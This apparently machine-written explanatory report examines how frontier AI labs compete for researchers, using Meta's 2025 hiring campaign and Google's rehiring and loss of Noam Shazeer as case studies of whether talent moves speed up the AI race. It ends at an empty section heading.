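# Competition for AI researchers and the race to build advanced AI

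## Why AI companies compete for researchers, and how that could speed up a race

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, compete to hire and keep a small group of scientists and engineers. In 2026 the main frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers. They recruit from universities and startups, and they poach employees from competitors. Press reports have put single offers at hundreds of millions of dollars. People who study the risks of AI follow the bidding because it might hasten the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to control, and because it might pull researchers away from working on how to control them. Some have asked whether the companies could agree to stop, but antitrust law makes such an agreement difficult.

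### What a frontier model takes

Building a frontier model takes computing power ("compute"), data and people. Compute means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. The data are mostly text, code and images. The people decide which designs to try, run the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens AI labs to organisms that compete for these resources and for the capital to pay for them.

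Compute costs the most. The research group Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
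| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings. The Anthropic column relies on press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. Staff took 15 percent of spending at MiniMax and 23 percent at Z.ai, even though Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* notes that the industry's pay is among the highest in technology. Compute bills have since grown. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

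These sums help to explain why AI companies pay researchers so much. A researcher whose judgement saved one percent of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 would have saved the company $41 million. In its briefing *Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025), the law firm Goodwin likewise argues that breakthroughs require both massive computing resources and scarce people who can use them efficiently. The companies are competing for a small part of the workforce. By Epoch AI's count of job postings, sales and related jobs are the largest category of openings at both Anthropic (31 percent) and OpenAI (28 percent).

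AI systems now do a growing part of the research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. But Axios (2026) reported in August that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. One person directing many agents also controls more compute than one person writing code by hand, so automation may raise what companies pay the best researchers before lowering it.

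### Capabilities work, safety work and race dynamics

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make models able to do more. Safety work is research meant to keep models under control, honest and hard to misuse, or to measure whether they are. One safety job, researching biological and chemical risks at OpenAI, has a base salary of up to $445,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment*. Capabilities work and safety work can be hard to tell apart. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer, and also makes it easier to sell.

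Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to go faster, or take less care, because rivals might get ahead. The pressure is strongest in a winner-take-all contest, where the first or best developer gets most of the reward. Two newspapers chasing the same story are in such a contest, because the paper that prints first gets the readers. Both editors would like another day to check the facts, but neither can count on the other to wait, so both print early.

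Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that AI development increasingly resembles a winner-take-all contest in which the winner's rewards include access to the best talent. On their account, when one company gains ground by cutting its safety testing, its rivals cut theirs to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same positions, with less safety than they wanted. Competition does not always have this result. Drug companies also race each other to market, but regulators must approve a drug before it is sold, and courts can make the manufacturer pay for harm. AI developers face few such checks.

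OpenAI worried in its charter that the late stages of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) might end up "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). AGI is a system that matches humans across the full range of mental work.

### The bidding from 2013 to 2026

Technology companies began to compete for these researchers in the 2010s, when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, proved commercially valuable. Most experts in the field were academics at the time. In 2013, Google hired Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto by buying the small company he had formed with two students, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University to run a new AI laboratory. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a four-year-old London company (SiliconANGLE, *Google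 reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves*, 2026).

Researchers also left large employers to start their own labs. OpenAI started in 2015 with Ilya Sutskever, a former Google researcher, as research director. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Each had spent two to four years at OpenAI, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

In 2024 large companies turned to license-and-hire deals, in which a company pays to license a startup's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the startup. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in its deal with the chatbot company Character.AI and brought back Noam Shazeer, a former Google engineer, with a team of his researchers (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). Microsoft made a similar deal with Inflection AI that year, and Amazon made one with Adept. In 2025 Meta tried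 to recruit researchers from rival labs with offers that press reports put at $100 million or more.

The best-known moves of 2026 ran between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic:

- In May Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left it, joined the Anthropic team that does pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The Chinese trade press traced the sequence in 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026).
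- On 17 June Shazeer, by then co-lead of Google's Gemini models, announced that he would join OpenAI.
- In the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, announced his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic.
- In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company. Google is a founding investor in it, according to Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, so this departure did not hand a researcher to a rival lab.

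Such moves remain few. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 publicly reported moves by 31 researchers between five labs from January 2025 to late August 2026, or fewer than two a month. Any unreported moves would add to this total.

### How hiring could speed up the whole field

When researchers move to a lab that gives them more computing power, they spend less time waiting for chips and can run more experiments in a year, so the field learns more. The moves of 2026 fit this pattern only loosely. Jumper, for example, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI may have had a narrow lead in compute over Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. However, a lab's total compute is a poor guide to what one researcher gets, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a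 year, so the comparison may have looked different by June.

Recruits also bring knowledge that was expensive to acquire. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs behind released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other exploration. A competitor that knows what worked can avoid much of that spending. Denain and Wu mention that competitors can find out through publications, rumours and studying a rival's models. They can also hire an experienced researcher, who remembers which ideas failed as well as which worked.

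How much a follower saves in practice is uncertain. Companies that learn from the leaders should be able to use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. MiniMax does use a larger share, about 23 percent, but Z.ai uses about 12 percent, close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

High, widely reported pay may draw newcomers into the field, including students choosing between physics, finance and machine learning. This would increase the total number of researchers, whereas poaching only moves them between companies. The effect is slow for people who start with a doctorate, but a physicist or financial trader with the right mathematics can switch much sooner. Newcomers also need chips, and where chips are scarce, adding researchers partly just makes everyone wait longer to use them.

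Rivals may also respond to a hiring campaign by spending more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the advantage of being first already drives research spending above what it would be without fierce competition. Spending on more chips and additional staff increases what the field can do, while higher pay for people already in the field changes who employs them.

Google's actions in the summer of 2026 show how hard it is to isolate the effect of hiring on the race. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its investment forecast for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. In August, weeks after the Shazeer and Jumper announcements, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work". Both moves could be responses to losing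 researchers, but Alphabet said that demand was outpacing its investment, and Pichai's message did not mention the June departures.

### How hiring could slow it

A researcher's departure disrupts the team, because colleagues inherit half-finished experiments and lose the person who knew why the team had made certain choices. *Pathways to AGI* describes every frontier organisation as constantly absorbing new talent while losing working knowledge. Google may be another example. Axios reported in August 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several top researchers, including Gemini's co-lead, had left for competing labs. Axios did not claim that the departures caused the delay, and part of the delay probably came before Shazeer's move, which he had announced only seven weeks earlier.

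Researchers also lose working time when they change jobs. Jumper said he would take some time to recharge before starting at Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Recruits then have to learn their new employer's code and tools. The total loss is probably small. If each of the 33 moves on Keenable's list had taken up six months, the field would have lost about sixteen researcher-years over twenty months. That would matter only if these people contribute far more than the average researcher, as their employers' offers imply.

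### Overtaking a rival and speeding up the field

When a researcher changes companies, the move can help one company overtake another without speeding up the field as a whole. Similarly, if a newspaper hires a rival's best reporter, it may well print a story first, but the public won't necessarily read that story any sooner than it would have otherwise.

The same holds for labs. Suppose lab A would reach some new capability in twelve months and lab B in fourteen, and B then hires a leading researcher from A. The field's overall pace depends on when the first lab gets there, whichever lab that is:

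| After the move | Lab A | Lab B | First arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs change places | 14 months | 12 months | 12 months, as before |
| The researcher has far more compute at B | 14 months | 10 months | 10 months, two months sooner |
| A's team suffers and B absorbs the recruit slowly | 13 months | 13 months | 13 months, one month later |

Lab B gains on lab A in every row, but the field as a whole speeds up in only one. Know-how mostly helps a company that is behind catch up, and it advances the frontier mainly when two leading labs have each solved a different part of a problem. Newcomers and additional chips are more likely to bring forward the date when someone first builds advanced AI.

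Early computer weather forecasting offers a precedent. According to *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a small group of talented researchers determined how fast the field progressed in its first years, and their migration, such as Carl-Gustaf Rossby's move to Sweden, helped determine which countries developed the technology. This history is good evidence that such moves change who leads, but much weaker evidence that they change how fast a field advances, because nobody can observe how forecasting would have developed had Rossby stayed in the United States. Similarly, rankings of AI models can show that a company rose after a hiring campaign, but not what would have happened without the campaign. Formal race models, such as the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), compare the speed of competing labs with their speed under a common rule, but this comparison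 rests on assumptions.

A researcher's move from one lab to another can speed up the race even if it adds nothing to the field's abilities. When the move brings lab B level with lab A, both have more reason to buy chips and shorten their tests, so advanced AI may arrive sooner. A closer race can also reduce safety without changing the arrival date, since a lab two weeks ahead of its nearest rival has less time to test before losing its lead than a lab six months ahead.

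## Meta's hiring campaign of 2025: did the money buy a place at the frontier?

In the spring of 2025 Meta had plenty of chips and large research teams, but its models were weaker than its rivals'. That summer it set out to catch up by hiring. By October 2026 one of its models scored two points below the leader on a widely used index. It is harder to say how much the recruits contributed, because Meta changed its computing budget, organisation and methods at the same time.

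### From Llama 4 to a new laboratory

Until then, Meta's models were called Llama, and Meta published their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download and run them. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, in versions called Maverick and Scout. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports scores of 18 for Maverick and 13 for Scout on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. Users had a "middling reaction" to the Llama family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and it did no better in independent rankings.

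In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, in a deal that also brought its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta. *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) called the plan for a laboratory under Wang a bid for relevance against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The $14.3 billion bought shares in Scale AI, so it does not measure what Meta paid Wang.

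Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff on 30 June. The unit took in Meta's existing model, product and fundamental research teams, as Shibu (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Wang became chief AI officer and led the unit with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub. The memo also named eleven other recruits. Siegler, in *Zuck's Eleven*, counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from the startup Sesame.

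Many of the recruits from OpenAI moved in groups. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren all signed on the same Friday. Ngo (2025) reported in *'I'll fight to keep every one of you'* that days earlier Meta had hired Trapit Bansal and three members of the team that helped launch OpenAI's Zurich office. Meta was therefore hiring people who already knew how to work together, which usually helps them become useful sooner.

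### The $100 million signing bonuses

The campaign's best-known figure, signing bonuses of up to $100 million, came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Fortune (2025). Altman was losing staff to Meta and had reason to make the recruits look mercenary. Lucas Beyer, one of the three recruits from Zurich, publicly denied that they had received $100 million to sign. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, and that offers of that size went to a few senior people and were not simple signing bonuses.

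Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly supported Altman's account. He said he had talked to "plenty of people who got these offers" and that they had turned the offers down, according to Burleigh (2025) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million*. But Amodei does not name a sum in the remarks Burleigh quotes.

Other figures are just as uncertain. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer of $250 million over four years to one startup founder. A figure of $300 million also circulated, but *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* says it is wrong for a group of the recruits.

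The offers combined a signing bonus, a salary and Meta stock. Meta typically tied the stock to performance, and the shares could take longer than the usual four years to vest, or become the employee's property. Anyone who left early could forfeit them. A reported offer of $100 million can therefore be accurate even if someone who quits after a year receives only a small part of it. Meta has not published what any of the eleven accepted.

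### OpenAI's response

In a memo to staff on 28 June, which Wired obtained, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". According to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, Chen wrote that he and Altman were working around the clock to talk to people with offers, and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp". He said he would fight to keep everyone, but not if it meant being unfair to their colleagues.

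In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 research and engineering staff special bonuses spread over two years. In December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees must work six months before any of their shares vest. The bonuses give people a reason to stay, while earlier vesting makes it less risky to join but also cheaper to leave.

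Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. Amodei said that the company assigned each recruit a level and did not negotiate it, and that it would be unfair to pay one person ten times more than an equally skilled colleague. Refusing was perhaps less risky for Anthropic because it already retained staff well. Burleigh reports that it had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, against 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Most of that period came before the campaign, so Meta may have been paying more partly because it had trouble keeping people.

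### What Meta released, and where it ranked

Meta released the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Several more followed.

| Release | Model | Score on the Intelligence Index at the time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | Behind one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (57), among others |
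| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Tied for third among US labs; Claude Opus 5 had 61 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | Behind only Anthropic's models, the best of which had 66 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |

The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the August scores from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, the September scores from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the October scores from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Artificial Analysis keeps revising the index, so a score means little outside its own row. The original Muse Spark scored 52 in April but only 43 on the scale in use by August. The gap to the leader on a given date is more informative than the score itself.

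The jump from Llama 4's 18 points to Muse Spark's 52 also overstates the progress. Llama 4 was not a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and such training raises scores on many of these tests. Muse Spark was also better at some tasks than others. On a test of practical office work, it was rated 1,427, against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Later versions improved most at this kind of task, and by September a preview of Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest score of any model on a test of banking customer service.

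Meta lost second place on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index. Sixty percent of the index now rested on tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train towards. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full still led one of the nine tests, but it cannot have scored above 50 overall, which put it at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists Muse Wonder, the version that Meta sells to developers, at 44. The earlier two-point gap therefore understated how far Meta was behind. This does not prove that Meta had trained towards the old tests, since the new index also gives different weights to coding and science.

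Meta has therefore gone from well behind to somewhere among the leading half-dozen developers, but it has not taken the lead. That is more than Altman predicted in 2025, when he said that trying to copy OpenAI "basically never works". Muse Wonder Full outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 56 to 53 on the index in use at its release, but GPT-6 Astra is ahead again on the revised index, with 57.

### Who left

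Within about two months of the memo, two recruits had gone back to OpenAI, and Field (2025), in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, asked whether Zuckerberg could keep the rest. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI units. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of that year to found a startup.

Andrew Tulloch, the subject of a disputed report of a billion-dollar offer, left Meta in September 2026. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had put off leaving until the company launched Muse. Meta was still recruiting. In August it hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines and then returned to OpenAI, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

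Some of the staff who joined Meta and then left worked on safety. In October 2026 Meta parted with people it had hired from Virtue AI, an AI safety company. A spokesperson told Gold (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned".

### What else changed

Meta's spending on computing grew by far more than it could plausibly have spent on recruits. Its capital expenditure, much of it for data centres and servers, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. If all eleven researchers in the memo had received $100 million each, the total of $1.1 billion would have been about 1.5 percent of capital expenditure in 2025. Meta also plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

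Meta also changed its methods and organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that its team spent nine months rebuilding the company's AI systems from scratch, including model design, training methods and data selection. In March 2026 Meta set up a separate engineering unit under Bosworth, which many observers saw as a hedge in case Wang's laboratory fell short.

The recruits probably sped up Meta's recovery. Meta was already one of the largest buyers of AI chips when it made Llama 4, so computing power alone had not been enough, and the things the team rebuilt are just what experienced researchers from OpenAI and Google would know how to do. But several developers caught up at the same time, and a company could do so without spending on Meta's scale. In early June 2026 two labs had a model above 50 on the index, and by mid-July six did. One of the six was Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup with a far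 smaller budget than Meta's, whose Kimi K3 scored six points higher than Meta's model of that month.

Sanders and Schneier doubted the whole approach in *Nature* two months before Muse Spark came out, arguing that teams rather than individuals do the most consequential science. They cited a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger collaborations had more impact. But this is weak evidence against Meta's campaign, because Meta hired groups of colleagues into a large organisation, and a team may still depend on a few people who know which experiments are worth running.

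### The economist's objection

Even if the money helped Meta, it may have done little for the field. Suppose only 1,000 people can do this work and training another takes years. If every company doubles its research payroll, the same 1,000 researchers earn twice as much. Economists call such a supply inelastic, meaning it hardly grows when pay rises.

The classic evidence comes from government spending. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research and development spending pays for salaries. He used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large regular survey of US households, to see how scientists' pay changed when federal research spending rose. Pay increased significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports from the same research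 that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the raises. This makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising everywhere.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how much research government spending buys may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they count higher wages as if they were more research. The spending also raised costs for companies that received none of it, since they had to pay their own scientists more. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that a government wanting more research should help to train more scientists.

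Meta's campaign fits part of this picture. OpenAI raised its pay but gained no researchers by doing so, and universities and small safety organisations have to recruit in the same market. The supply of people who have trained a frontier model may respond even less to pay than the supply of aeronautical engineers.

Goolsbee's percentages may still not carry over, for several reasons:

- Salaries took up most of the spending he studied. At frontier labs most of the money goes to computing, and an extra chip does add to the research that people can do, provided that chipmakers can produce more of them.
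- He measured the pay of whole occupations. Meta was bidding for a few dozen people, and what happens to their pay may say little about the wages of the thousands of engineers around them.
- The supply may respond faster now, because people from physics and finance can retrain quickly and AI agents do part of the work.
- A federal grant often pays people to go on working where they are. Meta's offers moved people, and a move can make someone more or less productive.

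### When does a move pay off for the field?

If 50 researchers in a field of 1,000 equally productive ones change employers, and each loses three months to leaving, resting and learning a new system, the field loses 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 researcher-years. The movers would have to become more productive to make up for that loss. Fifty moves is somewhat more than the 33 public ones that Keenable lists for 2025 and most of 2026.

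Each mover has nine months left in the first year, which comes to 37.5 researcher-years in total. To make up the loss, they must be 12.5 ÷ 37.5, or about 33 percent, more productive than in their old jobs. Over two years they have 87.5 researcher-years, and the necessary gain falls to about 14 percent. If each mover loses *L* years, the break-even gain over *T* years is *L* ÷ (*T* − *L*). This does not depend on the number of movers. It does not depend on their talent either, because talent raises the loss from pausing and the gain from improving in the same proportion.

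The result depends heavily on how much time a move really costs:

| What the move costs | Break-even gain over one year | Break-even gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of the mover's time | 33 percent | 14 percent |
| The same, plus one month for each of two former colleagues | 56 percent | 24 percent |
| Nine months of the mover's time | 300 percent | 60 percent |

The last row may be closest to Meta's case. The company's recruits spent nine months rebuilding systems, mostly redoing work that other labs had already done, and Meta's model was still behind three rivals at the end. That work helps Meta but does not advance the frontier. The row is too pessimistic if the recruits also found better methods, as they may well have.

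A gain of 14 percent over two years seems achievable for a researcher who gets much more computing power in the new job. Even then, the effect on the field is small. If the 50 movers each lost three months and then became 50 percent more productive, the field would gain 6.25 researcher-years in the first year, or 0.6 percent of its output. If each mover produced as much as ten ordinary researchers, the gain would be about 4 percent.

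### How rivals' responses change the sum

The example leaves out how other companies respond. Retention pay avoids some of the lost months by keeping people where they are, and news of it may attract newcomers. Both effects tend to speed up progress, though slowly. The weeks Chen and Altman spent talking people out of leaving tend to slow it down. Anthropic's decision not to match the offers had little effect on the pace either way.

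Spending on computing could matter much more. Sanders and Schneier put the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025, with $650 billion expected for 2026. If Meta's campaign led its rivals to bring forward even a small part of that increase, the additional chips would speed up the field more than all the researchers who changed jobs. But nobody has shown that it had this effect, and growing demand from customers would have justified much of the spending anyway.

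Meta's return also leaves the leaders less time for testing, because it adds a close competitor that released four versions of Muse Spark in five months. Meta's contribution to this pressure is again limited, since five other labs also scored above 50 on the index in July 2026.

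## Google's hiring and loss of Noam Shazeer: how much one researcher can matter

A year before Meta hired researchers in groups, Google made a deal reported at $2.7 billion largely to rehire one engineer, Noam Shazeer. He then helped lead Google's Gemini models for less than two years before leaving for OpenAI in June 2026. Four months later, a new Gemini model ranked first on the Intelligence Index, although Google may have begun work on it before he left.

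### The Transformer

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. In 2017 he and seven colleagues published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Most earlier language networks read a text one word at a time, but a Transformer takes in all the words together, so companies can spread the training over thousands of chips. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and draws information from the relevant ones.

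The paper lists its eight authors as equal contributors, and a footnote describes what each did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older design with this kind of "attention". Shazeer proposed the formula for scoring relevance and the idea of running several attention calculations side by side, and he was involved in nearly every detail.

He later published two influential papers alone. In 2019 he showed that those parallel calculations could share some of their data, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. In 2020 he tested changes to another part of the network that improved the model's quality. Meta was able to use a variant of the first idea and one of the formulas from the second paper in its Llama models without hiring Shazeer, because Google had let him publish.

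### The Character.AI deal

Shazeer and his colleagues also built a chatbot at Google before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google refused several times to show it to the public, and in 2021 he left to found Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas. The startup raised over $150 million and reached a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee* (Shibu, 2024).

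In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's language-model technology, and both founders returned to Google. Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* that the licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using the technology and license it to others. Google paid $2.7 billion, nearly three times the startup's earlier valuation, without buying the company. Kruppa and Thomas (2024) reported the price in the Wall Street Journal article *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius* and wrote that the startup had begun to struggle. They also reported that people at Google generally believed the main purpose was to rehire Shazeer.

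The $2.7 billion bought the licence and brought over part of the research team as well as Shazeer. The Journal put his own gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why such deals can escape merger review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the US government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. The law covers purchases of voting shares or assets. A license-and-hire deal usually involves neither, so a company can hire the people it wants without months of review. *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) summarises a panel of lawyers and economists, one of them a Google employee, who named this speed as the main attraction.

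US officials have looked into such deals mostly after they were done. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review. The inquiry was then at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. In February 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look more closely at such deals. The head of the FTC's competition bureau has suggested counting people as "assets", which would bring these deals under the filing rules.

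Blocking a group hire would be hard to defend in a US court. The Clayton Act, one of the main US antitrust laws, declares that human labour is not a commodity. The FTC also wants workers to be free to change jobs, and a block would limit that freedom. British law is more flexible. In 2024 the UK's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's team as a merger, although it then cleared the deal.

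The panel also discussed whether large companies use these deals to hoard talent. An economist from Harvard Business School pointed out that employees who arrive this way are about 25 percent more likely to leave in a given year than people hired directly; Shazeer, who returned to Google through such a deal, left after 22 months.

### Three Gemini leaders gone in seven weeks

Google made Shazeer co-lead of Gemini alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. He announced his move to OpenAI on 17 June 2026. Chang (2026) reported in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* that he would research methods of building models there.

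In the same week, John Jumper announced that he was leaving DeepMind after nearly nine years, according to *The AI talent war just escalated* (Lacsina, 2026). Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel went to Anthropic. All three had worked on AlphaFold and are better known for that than for any work on Gemini.

Dean then left on 5 August. His new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. He founded it with Vinyals and two other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet would invest in the company and supply it with computing power.

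All three Gemini co-leads had left within seven weeks, though only Shazeer went to a rival lab. On the day of Dean's announcement, Demis Hassabis also gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind, moving from chief executive to chairman. Google said the two changes were unconnected. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes a since-deleted post in which Peter Liu, a former Google employee, predicted more exits.

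### Gemini's standing with and without him

| Date | Shazeer's position | Google's standing |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Running Character.AI | Declares a "code red" after the launch of ChatGPT |
| Late 2025 | Gemini co-lead | Gemini 3 outperforms its rivals, and OpenAI declares a "code red" |
| Early August 2026 | Gone to OpenAI | Best released model ranks behind Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs |
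| 30 September 2026 | | Gemini 4 Argon matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October 2026 | | Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first |
| 18 November 2026 | | Gemini 4 Neon ranks third |

In the first three rows, Google rose after Shazeer came back and had slipped by the time he was gone. Reuters reported that he had been credited as a key figure in closing the gap with ChatGPT. But he may not have been decisive, because he was one of three co-leads and Google had other advantages during those years, including its own chips, a large research staff and co-founder Sergey Brin's return to hands-on work.

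The decline also began before he left. Google said on 19 May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship, would come out in June. It missed that date and then another in mid-July. Bloomberg reported that Google was still trying to improve the model's abilities, especially in coding, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. Google changed the training data in late June, but the results were "disappointing", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026).

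In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers blamed the delay on the company's neglect of coding. One of them dated the mistakes to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. The problem arose even though Shazeer was co-leading Gemini at the time, so his later exit cannot have caused it. His exit may have slowed the repair, because the failed attempt with new data came within two weeks of his announcement.

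Gemini's troubles probably also contributed to the departures. The employees who spoke to Nolan said people were leaving partly out of frustration at being behind. They also mentioned aggressive offers from rivals and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Google had paid some staff large retention bonuses, but one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

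By early September, Google had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days but still no flagship (Shao, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). It then moved on to the next generation, Gemini 4. Argon was its first proprietary model above the Flash class in over seven months (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Carbon took first place four weeks later and came second on coding agents, where Google had long been weak (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

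This recovery is good evidence that the remaining staff could finish a leading model without any of the three former co-leads. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was already directing Gemini 4's development, had stayed and now ran DeepMind. The recovery is weaker evidence that Shazeer was dispensable, because Google had begun training Gemini 4 by early August and some of its design may date from his time. Models that Google starts in 2027 will be better evidence.

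Rankings also change too fast to measure one person's influence. Carbon lost first place within three weeks, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shazeer had been at OpenAI for at most five months by then, which is little time for new research to reach a product.

### Alphabet's share price

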